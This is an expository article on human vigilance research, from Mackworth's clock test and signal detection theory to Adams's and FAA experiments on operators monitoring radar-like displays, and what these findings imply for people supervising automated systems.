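# Simple vigilance tests and the monitoring of complex automated systems: what carries over and what does not

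## What vigilance tests measure and what supervisors of automation do

Vigilance is the ability to keep watch for rare but important events. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define it in much the same way and distinguish it from related ideas such as arousal and alertness. Psychologists study it with vigilance tasks, in which a person watches or listens for infrequent, unpredictable signals over a long period. As the task goes on, people usually detect fewer signals or take longer to report them, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

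The subject matters in practice because so much work now consists of watching machines. An operator in a nuclear plant's control room does little by hand for most of a shift, but must notice when the automatic equipment goes wrong. Vigilance tests, however, were modeled on an older and rather different job.

### The wartime radar problem

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay searching for German submarines. On each aircraft, an operator watched a radar screen for the "blip" that a surfaced U-boat produced. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how crews keep watch, these operators had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. Submarines they missed went on to attack Allied shipping.

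Early in 1944 the command's operational research section, a group of scientists who analysed its flight records, tried to find out whether the watches were too long. Nobody had noted the blips that operators missed, so the scientists worked from the contacts that operators did make, as the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) recounts. If operators worked equally well throughout a watch, the number of contacts at any minute should depend only on how many watches lasted that long. For example, if half as many watches were still running at minute 70 as at minute 20, operators should make half as many contacts around minute 70 as around minute 20.

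Operators' efficiency peaked after about a quarter of an hour, then fell rapidly and stayed low after about 40 minutes. The section and a group of Cambridge psychologists independently concluded that no watch should exceed half an hour. Coastal Command settled on changing operators every 45 minutes; the average watch had previously run well over an hour.

This evidence is indirect. It is valid only if a U-boat was as likely to come within range late in a watch as early, and it does not separate the effect of staring at the screen from the general tiredness of a long flight. A laboratory experiment could control both when targets appear and how tired the observers are.

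### Mackworth's clock test

The Royal Air Force gave the problem to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, he first examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced their main features in the laboratory. He published the result in 1948.

The apparatus was a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, like the hand of a clock without numerals. It moved in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, lists three versions of the basic test: one hour of watching, two hours, or two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

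The double jump was a transient signal, one that vanished within a second or so. The pointer then carried on from its new position, and the face had no marks to show where it should have been, so anyone who looked away during the jump could not detect it afterward.

Accounts differ on how often the signals came. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, a popular account, gives about 12 per half-hour. Both would be right if Mackworth put 12 signals in 20 minutes of each half-hour and none in the other ten. If the half-hour figure is right, 12 of every 1,800 steps were double jumps, or one in 150. The signal rate, which is how often the thing to be detected occurs, was then 24 an hour. The event rate, which is how often anything occurs that the watcher must inspect, was 60 a minute.

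*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two hours. This loss is smaller than the "drastic" decline some retellings describe, but it would be serious on a submarine patrol. People also became slower to report the jumps they noticed. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance, which is evidence against lasting exhaustion.

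Mackworth also ran two-hour versions with added elements that are relevant to the comparison with more complicated work. In one, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, which lowered their overall performance. After an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder, and detections rose sharply. In the other, a second board showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned participants to be on high alert and expect more signals at that time. According to Shalev, this had no effect. So an interruption helped where a standing reason to be alert did not. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review, draws the same contrast and adds that telling participants how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

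### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

A count of detections does not show how a watcher responds to ordinary events. When a signal occurs, the watcher either reports it (a hit) or fails to (a miss). When an ordinary event occurs, the watcher either correctly stays silent or reports a signal that was not there (a false alarm). Someone who pressed the button at every step of the clock would score a hit on every double jump, but would be useless as a lookout because the presses would not distinguish double jumps from ordinary steps.

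Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, uses hits and false alarms together. It assumes that every event gives the watcher an impression of how much it resembled a signal, and that this impression varies even when the event is physically the same. Impressions of ordinary events form a bell-shaped spread, and impressions of signals form another, overlapping spread further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in units of their standard deviation. The response criterion is the point on the scale above which the watcher reports a signal. A strict criterion is high on the scale, so the watcher needs strong evidence before reporting a signal.

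With bell curves of equal width, sensitivity follows from two proportions:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 2.3 percent becomes about −2.

In an invented example, a watcher faces 100 signals and 1,000 ordinary events early in a watch, and the same numbers again later. Early on, the watcher scores 84 hits and 23 false alarms. The z-values of these rates are about 1 and −2, so d′ is about 1 + 2 = 3. Later, hits fall to 69 and false alarms to 6. The z-values are now about 0.5 and −2.5, so d′ is still about 3. The watcher can tell signals from ordinary events as well as before, but has become more reluctant to report a signal. A supervisor who counted only detections would wrongly conclude that the watcher had become worse at seeing the signals.

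The same 69 hits could have come about in other ways:

| Period | Hits per 100 signals | False alarms per 1,000 ordinary events | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 84 | 23 | 3.0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Later, looking away 18 percent of the time | 69 | 19 | 2.6 |

The last row is a problem for the theory. A person who looks away, or whose mind wanders, makes no responses for a while, so hits and false alarms fall in the same proportion. The formula then yields a lower d′ and a slightly stricter criterion, although neither changed while the person was watching. *The vigilance decrement* traces this third possibility to work by Jerison and Pickett in 1963 and notes that it is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

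Even specialists could miss this distinction. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant interpreted a rise in hits and a fall in false alarms as a stricter criterion. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained at the blackboard that this pattern meant better sensitivity, because a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. Mackworth's fall in detections alone is consistent with all three of the later rows.

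The remedy depends on why a watcher misses signals. Better contrast on the screen might help a watcher whose sensitivity has dropped, but it would do little for one who has stopped looking. A watcher with a strict criterion may need a different idea of how likely a signal is, or of how serious a false alarm is.

### A supervisor's watch in the same terms

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described a shift from active to supervisory control in 1970. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists nuclear power, air traffic control and robotic manufacturing among the fields where the work left to people depends on vigilance.

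A plant operator might monitor a tank in which an automatic controller keeps the liquid at a set level. The operator also has a few dozen other readings to monitor, some paperwork, and a colleague who calls with questions. If a valve sticks and the controller fails to compensate, the level slowly starts to fall.

For a supervisor of automation, the signal is an automation failure, an event that the automation should have handled but did not. A hit means that the operator notices the failure and acts. A miss is harder to define because the signal is persistent, meaning that it lasts for many seconds or until someone responds. If a tank is draining, for example, the reading will still be wrong a minute later, and probably worse, so the operator will very likely notice it eventually. The operator needs to notice it before the tank runs dry, so the natural measure is detection latency, the time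 from the start of the signal to the response that reports it.

The operator commits a false alarm by taking over from a controller that was working properly. Calculating a false-alarm rate, however, requires a count of the occasions when the operator could have raised one without cause. In the clock test, these occasions can be counted because the clock moves in steps, one per second. A tank level changes continuously, so an experimenter who wants to calculate d′ for this operator must first decide, more or less arbitrarily, how to divide the day into events.

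Sensitivity and the criterion still make sense as ideas. Sensitivity now depends less on eyesight than on knowing what the level ought to be, given what the pumps are doing. As for the criterion, a watcher's expectations and the likely consequences of being right or wrong both affect it. These pull in opposite directions for the operator, who has perhaps not seen the controller fail in a year and also knows what an empty tank would cost. Looking away, too, has changed its character. In the clock test it is a lapse. The plant operator has to look away from the tank in order to do the rest of the job, and the difficulty lies in looking back often enough. (Researchers call the habit of checking too seldom automation-induced complacency.)

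### The two tasks side by side

*Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963), from a research programme for the United States Air Force, drew this contrast early. Wartime radar and the experiments that followed it had a single source of faint, brief signals. The newer semi-automatic systems usually had several sources, and their signals stayed on for seconds or indefinitely and were often letters and numbers. The table adds the other differences. Its right-hand column describes a typical supervisory job, but real ones vary a good deal.

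| Feature | Mackworth's clock test | Supervising an automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Signal duration | About a second, with no trace left | Often many seconds, or until someone responds |
| Number of sources | One pointer | Several displays, sometimes dozens |
| Difficulty of the judgement | One step or two | Often a comparison of readings, or knowledge of what the system should be doing |
| Other duties | None in the basic test | Often other work at the same time |
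| Signal rate | About 24 an hour | Perhaps one failure in months |
| Length of watch | Up to two hours | Several hours, day after day |
| Practice | A new task, learnt for the experiment | Training, then months or years on the job |
| Consequences of a miss | A lower score | Possibly damage, injury or death |

Researchers call the left-hand kind of task simple. A complex monitoring task has several sources of information, or signals that a person must identify by comparison or interpretation. "Simple" describes the task's structure, not its difficulty. An experimenter can make the double jump of a pointer extremely hard to see by shortening the step, and the task is still simple. Monitoring a panel of 30 dials is a complex task, but it is very easy if a faulty dial turns red and sounds a horn.

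The wartime radar operators fit partly in both columns of the table. They had one screen and faint signals, as in the laboratory, but they also had training, long patrols and a great deal at stake. Their detections still declined. So practice and serious consequences do not by themselves eliminate the decrement, at least for signals like those in the clock test. Mackworth's telephone and danger-zone versions each made the clock test slightly more like the work in the right-hand column, but receiving one message in two hours is very different from managing fuel or steering an aircraft.

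The clock test and a whole supervisory job differ in every row of the table, so if detection differed between them, the cause would be unclear. It is more useful to ask which of these differences affect detection, and whether they improve or worsen it.

Common sense clearly suggests how some of these features affect monitoring, but not others. A signal that stays visible until someone notices it should be easier to catch, and 30 places should be harder to watch than a single pointer. The effect of other work is harder to guess, because it might draw a person's eyes away from the automation or keep that person awake. Experiments on complex displays, which Adams and others had under way by 1960, began to test such guesses by changing a few features at a time. Researchers still dispute how far results from the simple tests apply to real work.

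## Signals that stay on the display until someone notices them

Jack Adams, who led the Air Force programme at the University of Illinois, built his experiments around the displays of the newer semi-automatic systems. He was unsure what to expect, because the few earlier studies that gave people several things to watch had found no vigilance decrement. A busy display might be enough to keep people alert. Between 1960 and 1963 he and his colleagues ran nine experiments with watches of two and a half to three hours. Two of the experiments tested the effect of repeating the watch day after day.

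### A simulated air-defence display

Each participant sat in a sound-treated room facing a glass screen 22 inches in diameter. A projector behind the screen showed a film of aircraft symbols crossing a 1,000-mile area. The film advanced every four seconds, according to *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977), a later study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. An aircraft flying at 600 miles an hour would need about 100 minutes to cross the area, so the display looked almost still. Over a three-hour watch, though, aircraft drifted off the edge and new ones replaced them.

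Every symbol carried a three-digit number and the letter G. The signal was one G changing to an F, which stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. The participant reported it by pressing a button marked F and three more for the aircraft's number. A timer ran from the change until the first button press. Glancing away for three seconds could delay the response by at most three seconds, whereas in Mackworth's clock test it could make the participant miss the signal.

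Adams and Lawrence Boulter ran the first experiment in 1960, with six aircraft on the screen and 24 participants. After a practice session, in which an experimenter corrected their errors over an intercom, participants kept two three-hour watches. A letter changed once a minute on average in one watch (about 180 signals) and once every five minutes in the other (about 36). Participants detected at least 96 percent of the signals in every condition, which at the slower rate means one or two misses in three hours. The percentage did not fall as the watch went on.

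(*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes detection in Adams's complex tasks as "far from perfect", which does not fit these figures. One of the experiments it cites dates from 1965, after his final report, and may explain the difference.)

### Why misses turn into delays

A simple model shows the effect of the 20 seconds. Suppose an operator looks at each dial on a panel at regular intervals and always recognises a signal at a glance. The operator will catch every signal that lasts longer than the gap between looks. The chance of catching a shorter signal is its duration divided by the gap. For signals that the operator catches, the average delay is half the gap or half the signal's duration, whichever is less.

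| Seconds between looks | Chance of catching a 1-second signal | Chance of catching a 20-second signal | Average delay for 20-second signals caught | Average delay if the signal stays until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 5 s | 5 s |
| 20 | 5% | 100% | 10 s | 10 s |
| 40 | 2.5% | 50% | 10 s | 20 s |

Suppose an operator looks at the display every 5 seconds at first and every 20 seconds by the end. If signals last one second, detections fall by three-quarters. If signals last 20 seconds, detections do not fall but take four times as long, so an experimenter who counted only misses would not notice the decline in watchfulness.

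In the bottom row, looks are 40 seconds apart and the operator misses half of the 20-second signals, but the average delay for the rest is no longer than before. The average leaves out the signals that would have had the longest delays, because they vanished before the operator looked. So when signals eventually disappear, the average delay means little unless the experimenter also reports the number of misses.

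Thackray and colleagues later left their signals up for even longer. Forty-eight men each watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours. The signals were false altitude readings, which stayed on the display for up to a minute. Each man received 40 signals, and together they missed one of the 1,920.

Longer signals may help less when a person has only one thing to watch. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, lengthening a brief signal improves detection by smaller and smaller amounts, up to about four seconds. A person with a single display is probably already looking at it most of the time, whereas checking 36 aircraft could take more than four seconds.

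Adams measured detection latency because participants missed so few signals. Latency includes more than attention, since the participant must find the change, recognise it and reach for a button. In later experiments he timed the reach separately, and it took about half a second. Latency also leaves out false alarms, and his final report gives no count of them, though this omission is probably not serious for a change as plain as G to F. Vigilance studies still often rely on detection rates (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which also leave out false alarms.

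### Simple reports and decisions

The 1960 experiment also compared two ways of responding. Twelve participants only reported the change and the aircraft's number. The other 12 also had to decide whether the aircraft was above or below the centre line of the screen and whether its number was odd or even, and then press one of four extra buttons to answer.

Participants who only reported the change became slower over the three hours, while those who also made the decision did not. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Signal frequency did not reliably affect overall latency or the decrement.

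In 1961 Adams, Herbert Stenson and John Humes repeated the comparison and added a much more crowded screen. They divided 60 people into four groups of 15. Two groups watched six aircraft and two watched 36. For each number of aircraft, one group made simple reports and the other made decisions. Signals came every five minutes on average.

Participants took longer to find a change among 36 aircraft than among six, but the decrement was no worse with 36. Thackray and colleagues put the increase in latency at about one second over the three hours, and estimate the average latency with six aircraft at 2.4 seconds. Again, both groups that made simple reports slowed significantly, and neither group that made decisions did.

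The 1961 result is slightly weaker support for the effect of decisions than it looks. Adams describes a separate test of each group's trend, and even if two groups' trends hardly differ, one can pass such a test while the other narrowly fails. The direct comparison in 1960 is better evidence, although it rested on 24 people. R. A. Monty found the same effect in 1962, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

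It is less clear why a decision should help. Participants made the decision after they had seen the signal, so it cannot have made that signal easier to see. Adams thought that making decisions stimulated people and so kept them alert for later signals. This fits the arousal account of vigilance, but most of his other tests of that account did not support it.

One of those failures, a 1962 experiment, involved a different kind of mental work. Fifteen participants watched four small boxes, each displaying a number. Whenever a new number appeared, they pressed a button and then reported the number it had replaced, so they had to keep four numbers in mind for the whole watch. Another 15 participants only pressed the button. Both groups slowed down over two and a half hours, and the memory task did not help. Extra mental effort is therefore not enough by itself to prevent the decrement, and the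 benefit may be specific to choosing a response.

### Where to look and when

Adams and Boulter used the same four boxes to vary how far participants had to look from side to side. The boxes slid along a semicircular track at eye level. At the closest setting, the outermost boxes were 18 degrees apart as seen from the chair, and participants could check all four by moving only their eyes. At the widest setting, 144 degrees, they had to turn their heads. Each participant kept a watch at each of four separations, and each signal lasted five seconds.

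Participants detected 98 percent of the signals. They responded more slowly when the boxes were farther apart, but their latency did not rise faster over the watch. In a follow-up, small lights above the boxes guided participants' eyes from one box to the next. Changing the order of the lights from back-and-forth to random, or the reverse, did not reduce the decrement.

On the air-defence screen, the layout did affect how performance changed over time. Participants were slower to notice a change on an aircraft far from the others, and in the 1960 experiment this disadvantage grew as the watch went on. They seem to have concentrated on the part of the screen where most of the aircraft were, because a change was most likely there. Some of the decrement therefore came from a change in where people looked. A supervisor might neglect a lone instrument on a far wall in the same way.

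Adams and Boulter next examined the timing of signals. C. H. Baker had found a decrement when signals came at irregular intervals but not when they came more regularly. But his signals were brief, and participants missed some of them. A missed signal makes two intervals seem like one long one, so participants might never have learnt the true pattern. Signals that stayed on for five seconds largely solved this problem.

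Sixty people, in three equal groups, watched a single box that was blank until the number 20 appeared. The signal came exactly every 220 seconds for one group, at intervals of 120 to 270 seconds for the second, and at intervals of 15 seconds to 15 minutes for the third. The average interval was the same for all three. Responses slowed by about the same amount in every group over the three hours, so Adams could not confirm that irregular timing makes the decrement worse.

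The participants in this experiment had only one display to watch, the signal was obvious, and they knew exactly what to look for, but they still became slower. A persistent signal therefore reduces the consequences of the decrement without eliminating it.

The final experiment in this series combined uncertainty about when a signal would appear with uncertainty about where. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, watched three boxes spread over 144 degrees. The signals came at fixed or irregular intervals, and they either moved back and forth between the boxes in a regular order or appeared in a random box each time.

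Responses were fastest when participants could predict both the time and the place of the next signal. Irregular timing slowed them somewhat. Random placing slowed them much more, because a participant might be facing the wrong box and have to turn. Only one of the four groups slowed significantly during the watch. From the programme as a whole, Adams concluded that uncertainty about place may increase the decrement in some circumstances, and that uncertainty about time does not.

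Most of these features made people slower from the start but did not make them get worse any faster. For a designer, the overall delay can matter more than the decrement. A supervisor who takes four seconds to notice a fault throughout a shift is always slower than one who starts at two seconds and ends at three. Adams recommended putting displays close together, or combining several into one, so that operators would have less to search.

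### Training with feedback

Adams and Humes also tried to train people to respond faster. On each of four days, three groups of 15 people watched six aircraft for three hours, with a signal every minute on average. On the first two days, an experimenter told each person in one group, after every response, how their latest time compared with their own best average so far. The second group heard only the number of the aircraft that had changed, which gave no information about their performance. The third group heard nothing. On the last two days, nobody received any comments.

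The participants who had received feedback on their speed were faster on all four days, including the two without feedback. Those who had heard a voice give only aircraft numbers every minute did no better than those who had heard nothing, so the information about speed made the difference.

Latency still rose during each day's watch, so the training made people quicker overall but did not remove the decrement. Adams followed them for only two days after the feedback stopped, and he acknowledged that the benefit might not last.

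This kind of training also has a practical limit. The experimenter could give feedback only because he knew when each letter had changed. In a working plant, people may not know that a valve has stuck until an operator notices it, and even then they may not know when it stuck. An instructor could give such feedback in a simulator, where the instructor creates the faults, but the improvement might not carry over to the job.

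### When a second matters

Adams reports that average latency almost always rose by less than a second over a watch, and never by more than two seconds. Whether that delay is trivial depends on how much time the operator has to spare.

Suppose a valve sticks and a tank will run dry in ten minutes. The operator needs two minutes to open a bypass, which leaves eight minutes, or 480 seconds, to notice the fault. It makes no difference whether that takes 2.4 seconds or 3.4. Even a delay a hundred times as long as Adams's would leave time to open the bypass.

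Suppose a driver is supervising an automated car at 30 metres a second, about 67 miles an hour. A lorry is standing still 120 metres ahead and the automation fails to brake. The car needs 60 metres to stop once the driver brakes, which leaves 60 metres, or two seconds, to notice and respond. A driver who responds after 1.5 seconds stops 15 metres short of the lorry. One who responds after 2.5 seconds hits it at about 34 miles an hour. An experimenter would record both as detections, with latencies one second apart, but for practical purposes the second driver missed the signal.

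A small rise in the average response time can also conceal a few very long delays. If a participant takes two seconds to respond to each of the 36 signals in one watch and three seconds to respond to each in a later watch, the average rises by one second. It rises by the same amount if, in the later watch, the participant takes two seconds over 34 of the signals and 20 seconds over the other two. In a system that allows ten seconds for a response, only the two 20-second responses would count as misses.

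An average latency alone cannot establish that a decrement is harmless, because a designer needs to know how often the response comes too late. Adams plots only average latencies in his report. His high detection rates show that few signals on the air-defence display went unanswered for more than 20 seconds, but responses delayed by 10 or 15 seconds would have counted as detections. In 1977 Thackray and colleagues still considered the question open, partly because other experiments had by then found much larger increases in latency.

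### Is the decrement a serious threat?

In his final report, Adams concluded that the vigilance decrement was "no serious threat to most man-machine systems". He thought human monitors had a poor reputation because of research on brief, faint signals, which belonged to an earlier technological era. He limited his conclusion to complex tasks with letters and numbers, in which signals last several seconds, and noted that he had not tested any watch longer than three hours.

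Adams's tasks may have been too easy to show a loss. When people detect nearly every signal, the detection rate is at its ceiling and may hide a real decline in attention. The operator in the model above, for example, caught every 20-second signal while looking only a quarter as often as before. Adams's detection rate was therefore nearly useless as a measure of attention, but it was a reasonable prediction for a system that leaves a fault on display for 20 seconds and in which 20 seconds is soon enough. His participants also detected 98 percent of the five-second signals in the four-box experiment, so the result did not require the full 20 seconds.

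A more serious limitation is that the signals were easy to recognise, because participants only had to tell an F from a G and knew that no other change mattered. A wrong tank level may look normal, and if nobody recognises the fault while looking straight at it, leaving it on display for longer may not help much. Adams's participants also had nothing else to do, whereas a supervisor with paperwork and telephone calls may leave a display unchecked for minutes at a time.

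Adams's restriction covers much of this, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "most man-machine systems". The experiments support a claim about one class of task, in which faults are visible and there is time to spare. Extending that claim to most systems would require evidence that most systems belong to this class, and Adams describes new systems only in general terms and does not survey them.

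His participants also never had to wait long for a signal. He compared rates of one signal a minute and one every five minutes, and a failure once in every 100 hours of watching would be 1,200 times rarer than the slower of these. The decrement was similar at both rates, but that is weak evidence about what happens when signals are so much rarer.

The rarity of failures also weakens Adams's most optimistic claim, that people in industrial and military monitoring jobs are unlikely to show any decrement because their work often involves decisions. In his experiments, participants made a decision each time they detected a signal, so they made dozens of decisions in a watch and sometimes well over a hundred. A supervisor whose automation has worked faultlessly for a month has had no failures to make decisions about. Other decisions at work might have the same effect, but Adams did not test that.

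## Many displays and changes that must be worked out

Adams's participants watched for a G that turned into an F, and their response time rose by about a second over three hours whether the screen showed six aircraft or 36. If that held generally, a designer could add displays without making the vigilance decrement worse. But five years later, another group of psychologists found a much larger decline on a crowded screen. Researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration then used simulated radar displays to find out when crowding matters.

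### More symbols and fewer signals

W. C. Howell, W. A. Johnston and I. L. Goldstein published their experiments in 1966. As Thackray and colleagues describe them, participants watched an eight-by-eight grid of letters and numbers and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or disappeared. In one experiment the grid held 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols. Changes came either 36 or 90 times an hour, and the session lasted 100 minutes.

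Average latency rose in every condition. It rose by far the most with 32 symbols and only 36 changes an hour, from 8 seconds to 22. The longest latencies in that condition rose from 24 seconds to 46, while the shortest did not change. If a system allowed 30 seconds for a response, these participants would have responded in time at the start of the session, but not reliably by the end.

Their task made a demand on memory that Adams's did not. An F is still visible when the watcher looks for it, but to report that a symbol has disappeared, the watcher must remember that it was there.

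The number of signals also mattered, since roughly doubling it eliminated the extra decline on crowded screens. Howell and his colleagues thought this fitted Jerison and Pickett's theory that finding a signal rewards a person for looking, and so keeps them looking. Someone who looks hundreds of times and finds nothing gradually looks less, or goes on moving their eyes without taking much in. Adding symbols without adding signals makes more of the looks fruitless.

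Adams's results are hard to reconcile with this theory. His display of 36 aircraft produced only 12 signals an hour, so his participants had even less reward for looking than Howell's. Yet their performance declined no more than that of participants who monitored six aircraft. Thackray and colleagues could not explain the conflict.

### What an average conceals

In their own 1977 experiment, Thackray and colleagues divided 48 men into three groups, who watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. A small block of letters and numbers beside each aircraft included its altitude. The signal, which occurred 20 times an hour, was the number 999 in place of the altitude. The instructions described it as a malfunction that the computer had failed to detect.

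Average latency was 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 with 8 and 7.6 with 16. Only the men with 16 aircraft became reliably slower during the session. The longest latency for each of these men averaged 17 seconds in the first half-hour and 23 in the last.

A few very long delays can raise the average delay as much as a general slowing does, but the two probably have different causes. General slowing could come from tired hands or slower recognition. Occasional long delays look more like temporary lapses of attention.

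For the men with 16 aircraft, the longest of ten response times increased by six seconds, which by itself would raise the average of the ten by only 0.6 seconds. A designer who saw only the change in the average would probably ignore it.

The decline in Howell's most difficult condition must have been more widespread, with long delays becoming common. His participants received about 60 signals in 100 minutes, or about six in every ten minutes. Lengthening one response in six by 22 seconds would raise the average by less than four seconds, but the average rose by 14 seconds.

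Both groups of researchers attributed the long delays to lapses of attention, but slower scanning could produce the same pattern. If a person starts taking 20 seconds to scan the screen instead of 10, the longest delays double, but the shortest stay close to zero because a signal sometimes begins just before the person looks at it. The shortest delays therefore cannot show whether people had lapses or scanned more slowly. Also, in the 1977 data, the trend in the longest delays was statistically significant, but the trend in the shortest only narrowly missed significance.

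Thackray and colleagues also used electrodes near one eye to record when it closed. Six of the 16 men watching 16 aircraft closed their eyes at least once while a signal was waiting, compared with four in the 8-aircraft group and two in the 4-aircraft group. The closures lasted 2.4 seconds on average, which is too short to explain delays of 17 to 23 seconds. They may have been a sign of drowsiness, but heart rate, body movement and the men's own ratings of boredom and fatigue changed by similar amounts in all three groups.

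### Two aircraft at the same altitude

The agency's researchers next included a signal that participants had to work out. In *The Effect of Visual Taskload on Critical Flicker Frequency (CFF) Change*, Thackray and Touchstone (1985) had 40 students watch 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. Half the aircraft flew along each of two diagonal paths, with traffic in both directions.

The two kinds of signal each stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. One was a loss of data, which was obvious because three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The other was a matched pair, two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude, which could be on a collision course.

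Nothing on the screen marks a matched pair. An altitude of 310 looks perfectly ordinary until the watcher notices that another aircraft on the path is also at 310. With four aircraft on each path, there are 12 possible pairs to compare. With eight on each path there are 56, so doubling the number of aircraft more than quadruples the number of pairs. (A watcher who notices that one altitude has just changed has less to do, and need only compare that aircraft with the others on its path.)

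Participants rarely missed a loss of data on either display. The 20 people who monitored 8 aircraft missed one matched pair in total over two hours. Of the 20 who monitored 16 aircraft, 15 missed at least one. On average, they missed 0.6 of the 12 pairs in the first hour and 1.6 of the 12 in the second.

People with 8 aircraft may also have become less attentive, but the less crowded display may have left them enough time to notice the matched pairs anyway. Thackray and Touchstone pointed out that a miss may be a very long delay that the 90-second limit cut short. The average time to notice a matched pair rose by a similar amount on both displays. With 8 aircraft, each person's longest time in a half-hour averaged between 14 and 22 seconds, well under the limit. With 16 aircraft it averaged between 39 and 46 seconds, even excluding the pairs that people missed altogether.

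The researchers also measured the flash rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady, which tends to fall when people are mentally tired. It fell by about one flash per second in the 16-aircraft group and did not fall in the 8-aircraft group. This only weakly supports fatigue as an explanation, because the people whose rate fell most were not reliably the ones whose monitoring declined most.

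### Which parts of the job became worse

Thackray and Touchstone (1988), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, used the same task with 48 new participants, all of whom watched 16 aircraft. This time they also measured what participants did after noticing a signal.

A participant who noticed a matched pair pressed a button and then decided whether the two aircraft were flying towards each other. If they were, the participant selected one with a cursor, checked the new altitude the computer suggested, and entered it. If they were not, the participant only had to remember the decision, because the pair stayed at the same altitude for another minute and responding to it again counted as an error.

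| Measure | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice a matched pair | 19.8 s | 28.8 s |
| Matched pairs missed | 4% | 13% |
| Losses of data missed | None | None |
| Average time to decide whether a pair was in conflict | 6.3 s | 6.1 s |
| Wrong decisions | 2% | 1% |
| Second responses to a pair already judged safe | 4% | 3% |
| Steps left out, added or done in the wrong order | 2% | 4% |
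| Average time to move the cursor to a loss of data | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |

*Times compare the first and last half-hours. Percentages compare the first and second hours.*

Participants missed 21 of 576 matched pairs in the first hour and 77 of 576 in the second. None of the differences in the lower part of the table was statistically significant, and nobody missed any of the 576 losses of data.

The delays would matter to a controller. Every aircraft flew at 450 knots, so two flying towards each other came 15 nautical miles closer every minute. They would come more than two nautical miles closer in the nine seconds added to the average detection time, and 22.5 nautical miles closer if nobody noticed them for the full 90 seconds.

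Thackray and Touchstone concluded that a long watch affects attention and leaves decisions, memory and movement largely intact. However, they could measure decisions and movements only after a participant had noticed something. If attention comes and goes, they measured these only when participants were paying attention. The experiment could not test whether a person who decides quickly just after spotting a pair would decide badly during a lapse.

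### What people did with their eyes

A small camera in the console filmed each participant's face so the researchers could check whether people missed matched pairs because they had stopped looking. In 40 of the 98 misses, the recordings showed the participant's eyes for the full 90 seconds. In 39 of these, the participant's eyes were open and actively scanning the screen, and in the other the participant had looked away.

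The camera could not show which aircraft a person was looking at. Someone might have scanned the screen for 90 seconds without looking at one of the two aircraft, or might have looked at both and failed to connect them. More than half the misses were also unusable, partly because of how people sat, and people who slump may well be less attentive.

The losses of data provide stronger evidence. Participants received 288 of them in the second hour and missed none. If they missed 13 percent of the matched pairs because they ignored the whole screen for 90 seconds at a time, they should also have missed about 38 losses. Shorter lapses or slower scanning should have delayed their responses to the losses, but response times averaged about nine seconds throughout and did not reliably increase.

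So people probably kept looking at the screen but compared altitudes less effectively or less often. Thackray and Touchstone called this a failure of attention. It might also have been a way of saving effort, since a person can look for Xs without comparing any numbers.

Practice may also protect people's ability to spot an obvious signal. *Control and Automatic Processing During Tasks Requiring Sustained Attention* (1981) describes two experiments in which detection declined when people had to search with effort, but not in the usual way when they could detect the signal automatically. Three Xs always mean the same thing, so spotting them could become automatic, but an altitude of 310 matters only when it is part of a matched pair, so people have to keep comparing.

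But the decrement can occur even with obvious signals. The men in the 1977 experiment became slower to notice the number 999 among 16 aircraft. Xs may be easier to pick out among digits than 999, or having to compare altitudes may have kept the later participants looking at every aircraft.

Thackray and Touchstone compared three of the agency's experiments that used 16 aircraft and two-hour sessions. The signal was 999 in one, an altitude above or below a set limit in another, and a matched pair in the third. The more thought a signal required, the longer people took to notice it and the more their detection time increased during the session. This supports their explanation, but they made the comparison after the fact, and each experiment had different participants.

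Greater complexity does not always worsen the vigilance decrement. Wendy Darr had 68 students perform a simulated monitoring task and a simulated inspection task, and concluded that complexity may reduce hits, false alarms and the decrement. Her two tasks differed in several other ways, so complexity may not have been the cause.

### A scanning example

A simple calculation shows how people can look at a signal many times and still miss it. The figures below are invented, apart from the 90-second limit and the miss rates of 4 and 13 percent.

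Suppose a person watches 16 sources in a fixed order and looks at each for 0.4 seconds. One round takes 16 × 0.4 = 6.4 seconds. The person would look at a 2-second signal before it ended in 2 ÷ 6.4, or about 31 percent, of cases, and would look at a 90-second signal about 14 times (90 ÷ 6.4).

If the signal is obvious, one look is enough. If the person has to work it out, each look may have only a modest chance of success. Call that chance p. The person misses the signal only if all 14 looks fail:

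chance of a miss = (1 − p)¹⁴

With p = 0.20, the person misses 0.80¹⁴, or about 4 percent, of the signals. With p = 0.135, the person misses 0.865¹⁴, or about 13 percent, so a fairly small drop in p triples the misses.

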